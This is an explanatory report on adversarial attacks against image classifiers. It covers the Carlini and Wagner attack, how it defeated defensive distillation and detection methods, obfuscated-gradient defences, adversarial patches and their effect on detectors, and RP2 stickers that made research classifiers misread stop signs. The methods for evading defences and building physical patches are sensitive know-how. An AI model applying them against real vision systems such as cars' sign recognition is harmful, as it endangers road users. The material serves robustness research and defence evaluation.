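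At a high temperature T, small changes to the pixels affect the probabilities less, because the slopes shrink in proportion to 1/T. Papernot and colleagues expected this low sensitivity to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they called this an intuition that needed further analysis. They tested it with the saliency map attack on 100 images from each dataset, trying all nine wrong labels for each image and giving up after 112 changed values. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

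Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation could make the gradients used by the attack up to 10³⁰ times smaller, which they took as evidence of lower sensitivity. Carlini and Wagner traced the smaller gradients to the size of the logits. The stop sign classifier with logits of 4, 2 and 1 gives "stop" a probability of 0.844 at T = 1. At T = 100 the same logits give 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, so a network that has to reach 0.844 during training needs logits of 400, 200 and 100. When the temperature then returns to 1, the probability of "yield" is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers these networks use, so the computer stores both the probability and its slope as zero. In Carlini and Wagner's own networks, the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

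Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundaries between labels, so it doesn't change the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which depends only on those boundaries. The scaling had only made the adversarial examples harder for existing programs to find.

The saliency map attack that Papernot and colleagues used on distilled networks failed because it follows the slopes of the probabilities, which were now zero. The search by Szegedy and colleagues uses the logarithm of the target's probability, whose slope a program can't recover once it has rounded the probability to zero. Carlini and Wagner fixed this search by using their own function f, and say that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also work. A version of the saliency map attack that uses logits fails for a different reason. It gives a rise in a very unlikely label's logit as much weight as a rise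 in the target's, so it won't change a pixel if doing so would add 10 to the target's logit but 15 to the least likely label's. The fast gradient sign method still failed with the logits divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Their own attacks use logits and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances for a random wrong label.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
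|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Even so, a change of 0.023 is only about six brightness steps. (For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an L∞ distance of 0.002 on the distilled network, less than a quarter of the figure for the ordinary one. This is probably a misprint.)

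In the original experiments, the success rate on MNIST fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same fall when they reran the saliency map attack. With their L2 attack, the temperature had no effect on the average distance (correlation −0.05).

Carlini and Wagner then broke defensive distillation a second time, without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on another, raising κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer harder, but an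 attacker could still fool the distilled network by training a separate network and computing examples on it.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence should attack the defended network directly with a strong method and check whether high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network transfer to it. Papernot and colleagues later published an extended version of distillation that dealt with the numerical problems. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes the defence as gradient masking, meaning that it deprives the attacker of useful gradients.

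### Ten ways to detect an altered image

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples, which seemed easier than labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Some methods used a second neural network as a detector. Others looked for statistical differences between natural and altered images, or blurred or randomised the input.

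An attacker unaware of the detector runs the L2 attack on the classifier alone, and six of the ten detection methods did much worse against this than their inventors had believed. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the function that the L2 attack minimises. Against such an attacker, five methods gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple image collections.

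A method by Gong and colleagues illustrates the second kind of attack. It trains a separate network to tell natural images from altered ones, with a score Z_D that is positive for altered images. On MNIST it caught 98% of the examples from an attacker who ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined classifier and detector into a single network with one extra label, "adversarial", whose logit is

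(Z_D + 1) · max Zᵢ

where the maximum runs over the classifier's logits. If the highest of these is 4 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra label gets a logit of 6 and wins. With a score of −0.5 it gets 2, and the ordinary label stands. An attack that makes the combined network output "3" has therefore fooled both parts at once, and the existing L2 attack can do this without any change to its method. It succeeded every time. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

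The formula is almost linear in the detector's score, so a single constant c suits the whole search, as it does with f. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against strong iterative attacks, and many defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven seemed strong only because their gradients were unusable, as had been the case with distillation.

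The defences spoiled the gradient in different ways, and each needed its own remedy:

- Some process the image with a step that has no useful slope, such as sorting brightness values into a few levels. The attacker runs this step normally when computing the label but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image, it can simply be left out of the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
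- Some change the image or the network at random on every run, so that one gradient says little about the next run. The attacker averages over many runs, using expectation over transformation.
- Some pass the image through a long loop of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the loop.

With these methods they broke six defences completely and one partly, while staying within each defence's own limits on image changes. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The partly broken defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy.

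Both of the defences that kept their gradients were forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. One was 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031. The other's inventors claimed only about 16% accuracy, under changes half that size. Athalye and colleagues say this claim was modest because the inventors had tested their defence properly, with the Carlini and Wagner attack.

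The study also lists signs that a gradient is misleading: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, a transfer attack does better than a white-box one, or an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. Defensive distillation would have shown the second sign, because its gradients stopped the older white-box attacks but adversarial examples made on an ordinary network still fooled it.

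The original L2 attack played a small part in this work. Athalye and colleagues used its formulation for defences that limit the L2 distance, and projected gradient descent for those that limit the L∞ distance. They thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than whether the method was iterative.

### Where the attack stands now

AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced in 2020, is now the usual test for a fixed limit on the L∞ distance. It runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against defences that make gradients unreliable.

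One component of AutoAttack uses a function closely related to Carlini and Wagner's f. It divides the margin between logits by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 2/3, and logits of 400, 200 and 100 give 200/300, the same value. The scaling that made distillation look strong would therefore not affect this function.

Researchers still report results for the older Carlini and Wagner attack alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, "C&W" and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable. Its "C&W" runs for 30 steps within a fixed L∞ limit of 8/255. The original attack searched for the smallest change, with up to 200,000 steps per image, so the two versions probably share little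 more than the function f. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, uses the attack in its original role, for L2 distances.

The Carlini and Wagner attack has fallen behind other attacks at finding the smallest change quickly. *AttackBench* gave every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network, enough for about 1,000 steps, and scored it against the best result any competing attack achieved on each image. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack found a smaller change. The Carlini and Wagner attack was not among the top five for any distance. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the attack by Rony and colleagues led with 92.9%. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. It scored 62.5%, succeeded on 86.2% of images and took nearly four times as long as the leader. The comparison is fair for users who need quick results, but it puts this attack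 at a disadvantage because 1,000 steps are half a percent of what its inventors allowed.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, shows how much defences have improved since then. In an April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 table, the best network correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images attacked with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best score under attack is 42.66%. The CIFAR-10 table has no entries from after 2024, so newer defences may have done better.

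AutoAttack can also overestimate a network's robustness. MeanSparse, the network in second place, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% once the attack used BPDA. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still counts it as the most robust. He also calculated that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks averaged 53.44% under AutoAttack, and that on unaltered images they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

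### Classifiers for road signs

The road-sign classifiers used in research resemble Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, though the two did not test road signs themselves. Researchers mostly train these classifiers on two collections. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,839 images of 43 types of sign, and the American LISA collection has over 7,000 annotated signs of 47 types, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024). That study scales both sets of images to 32 by 32 pixels and uses three small networks that have become standard in this research.

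*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes a typical LISA classifier. To avoid rare signs and very blurred pictures, the researchers kept only the 16 types of sign with the best images, which left 3,509 images for training and 1,148 for validation. Their network had three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and one layer that combines the results. It correctly labelled 98.69% of the validation images and all 40 of the stop signs set aside for attacks. Each of those 40 signs that an attack causes the network to misread raises the attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

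*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) trained two classifiers on 11,400 GTSRB images of German speed-limit signs in eight speed categories. The classifier for images 32 pixels wide was 98% accurate, and the one for images 128 pixels wide was 98.5% accurate. The paper used a third network, which had a different design and was 99.6% accurate, to test whether adversarial examples computed on one network would transfer to another.

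A classifier's high accuracy is no reason to expect it to resist the attack. The MNIST network labelled 99.5% of digits correctly, yet the attack succeeded on every image. A sign classifier with 32 by 32 colour inputs has 3,072 values for an attacker to adjust, the same number as the CIFAR-10 network. Unless its training included some protection, such as adversarial examples, a white-box attack should be expected to succeed on it with similarly small changes.

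Such a classifier has an easier job than a car, because it receives a picture already cropped to the sign. Researchers also disagree on how realistic the pictures are. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) values LISA for its motion blur, weather and partly hidden signs. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) says that LISA's images come from controlled settings, and tests a LISA classifier on Google Street View pictures. Those pictures show real streets, but the researchers made all their alterations on a computer.

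### What an attacker at the roadside cannot do

In all these experiments, the attacker edits the pixel values that the network receives. To do that in a car, an attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network, and with that much access could probably change the predicted label directly. Someone at the roadside can change only the surface of the sign, not the sky behind it or the camera's noise, whereas the digital attack can alter every pixel in the picture.

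The small size of the changes becomes a weakness on the road. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ change for a random label was about three brightness steps, and a passing cloud can shift a sign's brightness by much more. Fine detail also disappears when the image is scaled down. The printing templates in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* are at least 500 pixels wide, so each pixel of an input 32 pixels wide combines at least 15 by 15 template pixels, even before a camera adds blur. The car's movement also changes the pixels from one frame to the next.

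Carlini and Wagner regard attacks on self-driving cars as realistic, citing another group's experiment in which altered pictures still fooled a network after being photographed.

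## How the adversarial patch is built and how well it works

Printing and photographing an altered picture undoes many attacks, especially those that rely on the finest changes. The attack on the invented stop sign from the start of the report succeeded because thousands of tiny changes each lowered the "stop" logit, by 1.54 in total. If someone prints the altered picture, photographs it and crops the photo one pixel too far to the left, each change lands on a neighbouring pixel with its own slope. If neighbouring slopes are unrelated, about half of the changes push the logit the wrong way, and it moves by only about 0.03, as it would with random changes. Blur also weakens the attack because it averages changes that point in opposite directions. The camera's distance and angle rearrange the pixels even more.

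### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the loss. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photo and cut out the pictures. They held the phone roughly parallel to the page in ordinary indoor light and did not otherwise control distance or angle.

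They compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that take many small steps. One accepts any wrong label, and the other aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the share of successful attacks that photographing the image undid, so that the network classified it correctly again. ε is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

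| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Small steps, any wrong label | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Each figure comes from at most 102 images, so small differences mean little. The fast method changes nearly every number by the full ε, and its coarse pattern clearly survived best. Attacks that take small steps find subtler patterns, which the printer and camera destroy more easily. The last row probably overstates how well the targeted attack survived, because a picture counts as surviving if it gets any wrong label, even one that the attacker didn't choose.

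Carlini and Wagner's attack also takes many small steps towards a chosen label. For a random ImageNet label, its average L∞ change was smaller than any in the table. Kurakin and colleagues did not print examples from that attack, but probably few would survive printing.

Attacks that take small steps often failed once printed and photographed, even when the network had been confident in its wrong answer. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. When any wrong label counted as a success and ε was 16, photographing the prints undid 60.0% of these attacks, compared with 40.4% for randomly chosen images. They suggest that such attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which photographing disturbs.

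They also applied single distortions on a computer, with ε at 16. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks that take small steps. A passing cloud, which darkens the whole sign, is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for an attacker than slight blur. In the stop sign example, adding the same amount to every number raises the "stop" logit at about half of the numbers and lowers it at the rest, so most of the effect cancels.

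The attacks in this experiment did not account for the printer or camera, so an attacker who accounted for them could expect better results. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone. The ordinary attacks failed after printing, and the network labelled the photographed pictures correctly. When the attack computed its loss from the network's outputs for the photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, even though no pixel value changed by more than 16 steps. Small changes can therefore survive printing if the attacker accounts for it, at least with a known printer and a camera held straight.

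### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made this allowance general with expectation over transformation (EOT). Their program looks for an altered image x′ that works on average over many random views:

maximise E[ log Pr(ŷ | τ(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ]

Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the network gives the target label ŷ. Here τ, which was a threshold in the L∞ attack, is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of size or added noise. E is the mean over all transformations in the chosen range, and d is the colour difference between the two transformed images, on a scale that roughly follows human perception. The constant λ balances success against visibility, as c does in Carlini and Wagner's formula.

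The program can't compute the mean over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few views at random and averages their slopes. Suppose the slopes for one pixel are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 in three views. The mean is 0.2, so the program brightens the pixel. If the slopes for another pixel are 0.9, −0.9 and 0, the mean is 0 and the program leaves the pixel alone, although brightening it would help a great deal in the first view. Over thousands of steps, this averaging removes the adjustments that work from only one position.

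Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. The transformations enlarged the photograph by up to 40% or shrank it by up to 10%, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, moved it, changed its brightness and added noise. They tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of these tests and the correct label in 0.9%.

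For solid objects, the program changed only the colours on the surface and calculated how the object would look from different sides. The average success rate was 83.4% across 200 cases, which covered ten simulated objects with 20 target labels each. Results varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points.

They then 3D-printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times from various sides. For these objects, they added a wide range of lighting and possible errors in the printed colours to the transformations.

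| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. For the altered prints, many of the wrong labels other than the target were close to it, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

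Two objects are a small sample, and Athalye and colleagues chose the camera positions by walking around them. The simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas a road sign looks ten times larger to a driver at 5 metres than at 50. A wider range of views generally needs a larger change to the object, and some ranges are so wide that no change would work in every view.

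### Pasting a patch into an image

The adversarial patch has this wider range because it doesn't need to be invisible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) let the attacker change one area of the image as much as they like, but nothing outside it. Unlike the pattern of Athalye and colleagues, theirs must also work in scenes that the attacker has never seen.

They describe the pasting with an operator A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x an image, l a location and t a transformation. (In Carlini and Wagner's formulas, t was the target label.) The operator first rotates and resizes the patch according to t and then puts it on the image at l. Brown and colleagues write this out with a mask in the workshop version of their paper. In simplified form, it is

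A = M · P + (1 − M) · x

P is the transformed patch, already moved to its location. The mask M is 1 wherever the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel.

A row of five grey pixels might have the values (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). Pasting a patch of two pixels, (1.0, 0.0), over the second and third gives (0.7, 1.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.6). The patch replaces the old values, 0.3 and 0.5, instead of adding to them. The result is a valid image as long as the patch's values stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

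The operator consists of multiplications and additions, so backpropagation can trace the slopes at the covered pixels back to the corresponding pixels of the patch. This also works after the patch is rotated or resized, when one pixel of the pasted image may depend on several patch pixels.

### The objective

The attacker then looks for the patch with the highest value of

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

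where E is the mean over random images, locations and transformations. This is EOT with two differences. The mean covers different scenes as well as different views, and the formula has no distance term, so nothing keeps the patch inconspicuous.

Training starts with an arbitrary patch and repeats the same few operations:

1. Draw a batch of images, and for each one a random location, rotation and size.
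2. Paste the patch into every image.
3. Run the network and take the logarithm of the target's probability in each image.
4. Average the slopes of these logarithms for each pixel of the patch.
5. Move each pixel of the patch a little way along its average slope.

The patch is optimized by gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent but increases a function's value instead of decreasing it. In the code that Brown and colleagues published, only the patch changes.

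The logarithm makes the training concentrate on placements where the patch fails. Suppose the network gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 in one placement and 0.01 in another. Training could add 0.09 to either probability, raising the first to 0.99 or the second to 0.1. The table shows how each change affects the objective.

| Placement | Logarithm at the start | 0.01 raised to 0.1 | 0.9 raised to 0.99 |
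|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Probability 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Probability 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Mean | −1.80 | −1.03 | −1.77 |

A plain mean of the probabilities would rise from 0.47 to 0.50 in both cases. The slope of the logarithm with respect to the target's logit is one minus the probability, or 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 for the three placements. The slopes of the plain probability are 0.09, 0.25 and about 0.01, so the placement that needs the most improvement would have almost no effect on how the program changes the patch.

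This logarithm is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for the target label. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, that loss produced adversarial examples farther from the original image. This doesn't matter for a patch, because the attacker doesn't need to keep the change small, and extra confidence gives the patch some margin for poor light or an awkward angle.

### Several networks and a disguise

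A patch that one network classifies as a toaster may depend on peculiarities of that network. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained a single patch on several networks at once. The program adds up the objective over all the networks, so a pixel changes most when moving it in the same direction helps on all of them. This makes a transfer attack more likely to succeed.

For a less obvious patch, the attacker can add a limit on how far any pixel may move from a chosen picture p₀:

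‖p − p₀‖∞ < ε

In their experiments, Brown and colleagues used a softer version, which penalised the L2 distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern. They also cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The program balances the patch's resemblance to the pattern against the success of the attack, much as Carlini and Wagner balance distance against f.

### Success by patch size

Brown and colleagues tested "toaster" patches on five ImageNet networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) under four conditions:

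- They trained a patch on one network and tested it on the same network.
- They trained a patch on all five networks and averaged its success over them.
- They trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth, which had no part in the training.
- They pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster for comparison.

The researchers tested patches covering from 1% to 50% of the image. For each size, they pasted the patch at a random location in each of 400 random test images. With that many images, chance alone can shift a success rate by up to about five percentage points either way.

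*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the resulting curves as showing that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases on the networks it was trained on, and that a disguised one had to cover about 35%. In an image 299 pixels wide, a round patch covering 10% is about 107 pixels across, and one covering 35% is about 200. The picture of a real toaster did much worse than the trained patches at the same sizes, so the patch's effect doesn't come only from looking like a toaster.

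A sticker can easily cover 10% of a picture cropped to a road sign. To cover 10% of a whole camera frame, it would have to be as large as a billboard or very close to the car.

Smaller patches work under easier conditions. Karmon and colleagues used a square covering 2% of the image, with a fixed size and no rotation. They trained it on one network over random images and locations, using the margin between logits. Patches with printable colours, placed in a corner of 100 new images, produced the target label in 74.1% of cases. Success depended strongly on the target. "Baseball" was an easy target for most photographs and "volcano" was a hard one, possibly because a small square can show a baseball's texture but not the outline of a mountain.

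They also trained a patch for just one image and one location. It often succeeded there, but after a shift of a single pixel the network confidently gave the original label again. This patch was fully visible and used pixel values too bright or too dark for a real picture, so a large change doesn't guarantee that an attack will survive a change of view. The adversarial patch works in different positions because it is trained over many placements.

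### Unfamiliar networks

In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), Pintor, Angioni and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale. They trained ten patches on three older networks together, each patch for a different label and covering about 5% of the image. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 photographs and tested 127 networks on them. Networks outside the training group ranked the target label first less often, although it often rose into their top five or ten. The patches almost never made adversarially trained networks choose the target label, but they still caused other errors.

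*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested one of these patches at random positions. The patch made four standard networks misclassify between 37% and 57% of the images that they had labelled correctly without it. The highest rate, 57%, was for ResNet-18, one of the three networks that Pintor and colleagues had trained the patch on. Any wrong label counted as a success, and some of the errors may have occurred only because the patch covered the object.

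The patch's success also depended on its position. On ResNet-50, it succeeded in 39% of cases at random positions and in 46% when a second program placed it over the most recognisable part of the object. For 84% of the images, at least one position caused an error. An attacker who can place the patch carefully therefore has a better chance than the averages suggest, and an attacker who must use whatever surface is available may have a worse chance.

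*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patch attacks designed for convolutional networks also work on vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into tiles and relates the tiles to each other. Success rates ranged from 40.04% to over 99%, depending on the model and its training.

### The printed sticker

Brown and colleagues used an ordinary colour printer to print the patch trained on all five networks, then laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. The researchers advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

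This is a demonstration, not a measured success rate, and VGG16 was also one of the networks used to train the patch. The sticker had some effect on Demitasse, another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers suggest that printing may be partly to blame, since they had not adjusted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce.

The digital curves may therefore be a poor guide to how well printed patches work. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark with over 14,000 photographed traffic signs, found that success in simple digital simulations did not predict success under realistic conditions.

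### Why the patch works

Brown and colleagues trace the attack to the task a classifier learns. A photograph may show a banana, a notebook and a table, but only one label counts as correct. The network must therefore learn to pick out the object that stands out most, and a patch can stand out to it more than any real object.

Gradient tests by Karmon and colleagues do not fit this explanation well. They took images that the network mislabeled because of their own patches, and used gradient steps to alter the images and restore the original label. If the network had been responding only to the patch, most of the necessary changes should have fallen inside it. Many fell outside, on the features of the real object, and in some images the patch hardly changed.

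That evidence is weaker than it may seem. A gradient shows where a small change to the pixels would help most, but those pixels need not be the ones that caused the error. The network may respond so strongly to a patch that small changes to it make little difference. The tests also used smaller patches than Brown and colleagues did, and the explanation might hold only for some patches.

### What a patch does to a detector

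A detector doesn't have to choose a single object, so Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster where the patch is and to find everything else as usual. If they are right, a patch beside the road might make a car detect a sign that isn't there, but it would not stop the car from detecting the real ones.

*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) tested two kinds of patch on the detector YOLOv3. It measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Without a patch, YOLOv3 scored 55.4. Both patches appeared at random locations and were 80 to 120 pixels wide in images of 416 by 416 pixels, covering about 4% to 8% of the area.

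The first was DPatch, an earlier design by Liu and colleagues, which is trained to make the detector report a chosen object where the patch is. With printable colours, it reduced the score to 39.6, only slightly lower than a random picture of the same size did. The detector often recognised the patch with high confidence but still found the other objects, as Brown and colleagues had expected.

Lee and Kolter's own patch had no target label. They optimized it to raise the detector's loss on the objects actually in the picture, which was highest when the detector missed them all. This patch reduced the score to 13.8. When they counted only detections with at least 0.5 confidence, the usual setting for live video, the score fell from 40.9 to 7.2.

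Lee and Kolter attribute the gap to how YOLOv3 divides an image into a grid of cells. DPatch's objective depends mostly on the one cell that contains the patch, so the detector incurs little penalty for finding objects elsewhere. Their own objective includes every cell that contains part of a real object. Brown and colleagues were therefore right about patches that imitate an object, but a patch trained to suppress objects can affect parts of the image it does not cover.

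The scores slightly overstate this effect, because a patch at a random location sometimes covers an object and false detections also lower the mAP. Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam, where it made uncovered objects disappear from the detector's output. The patch had less effect on objects farther from it. When it was at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those detected with the highest confidence.

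They suggest that a sign on the pavement could hide pedestrians, cars and street signs from a self-driving car. Their webcam test is far from showing this, because the patch hid moving objects as long as it stayed still itself, whereas anything at the roadside moves and grows in the view of a passing car. Putting a sticker on the road sign itself avoids having to affect an object elsewhere in the picture, and most research on road signs has used this approach.

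### The two attacks compared

The adversarial patch and the Carlini and Wagner attack both use a network's gradients to push its output towards a wrong label the attacker has chosen. They differ in what they optimise and in what the attacker can do with the result.

| | Carlini and Wagner attack | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the program optimises | Minimises the size of the change plus c times the function f, for one image | Minimises the average cross-entropy for the target label over many images, locations and transformations |
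| What may change | Any pixel in the image, but as little as possible | Only the pixels under the patch, by any amount |
| Knowledge needed | The logits and gradients of the target network; a larger κ helps examples transfer to other networks | The gradients of one or more networks; training on several helps the patch transfer, though less reliably |
| Reuse across scenes | None; each image needs a new run | One patch works in many scenes, including new ones |
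| Visibility | Often too small to notice | Conspicuous; a disguised patch has to be larger |

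## Printed road signs tested on research models

Stickers on a road sign can change only part of what a camera sees, and they have to keep working while a car drives towards them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed an algorithm for this situation, called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). RP2 has much in common with both the Carlini and Wagner attack and the adversarial patch. It produced black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign "speed limit 45".

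### How RP2 computes a sticker

Like Carlini and Wagner, Eykholt and colleagues look for a small change δ that produces a target label t. They also minimise a weighted sum, with one term for the size of the change and one for how far the network is from giving the target label. Their full objective is

minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t) ]

J is the network's loss for the target label, and the constant λ weights the size of the change. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the sign and the background stay unchanged. RP2 adds its change to a fixed place on one sign, whereas the adversarial patch, which also uses a mask, replaces the pixels it covers and can be placed anywhere in a scene.

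E is the mean over many pictures xᵢ of that sign. EOT computes its random views of an object, but Eykholt and colleagues expected computed views to miss some physical effects, so they photographed a real sign from different distances and angles and in different light. They then varied the photographs with random crops and changes of brightness. The function Tᵢ fits the sticker to each picture. If the sign appears tilted by ten degrees, Tᵢ tilts the sticker equally.

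NPS stands for non-printability score, a term that Sharif and colleagues had introduced for printed glasses that fool face recognition. For each colour in the sticker, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the results. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A sticker colour of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4, or zero. A grey of 0.3 scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.024, and pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.045. Minimising the score moves each colour towards one the printer can produce.

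The stickers' position affects how well they work. To find good positions, the researchers first run the program with a mask over the entire sign and measure the size of the change by the L1 norm. This norm favours changes concentrated in a few places, which show where the network is most sensitive. The researchers then put a mask shaped like graffiti over these places and run the program again with the L2 norm. They did not publish the code for finding the positions, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused their stop-sign positions when it compared RP2 with other attacks.

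### Fifteen camera positions and a drive

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and distinguishes the 17 most common signs in the LISA collection, with 91% accuracy on test images. The researchers trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs but replaced the German stop signs with American ones, because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate on test images and 99.4% on their own 181 images of stop signs.

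For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label and had correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until they passed it. They classified every tenth frame, since a car would probably not have time to classify them all.

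| Change to the sign | Classifier and target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a faded stop sign | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti words | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 10 of 15 | no test |
| Stickers that look like abstract art | LISA-CNN, "speed limit 45" | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers that look like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN, "speed limit 80" | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
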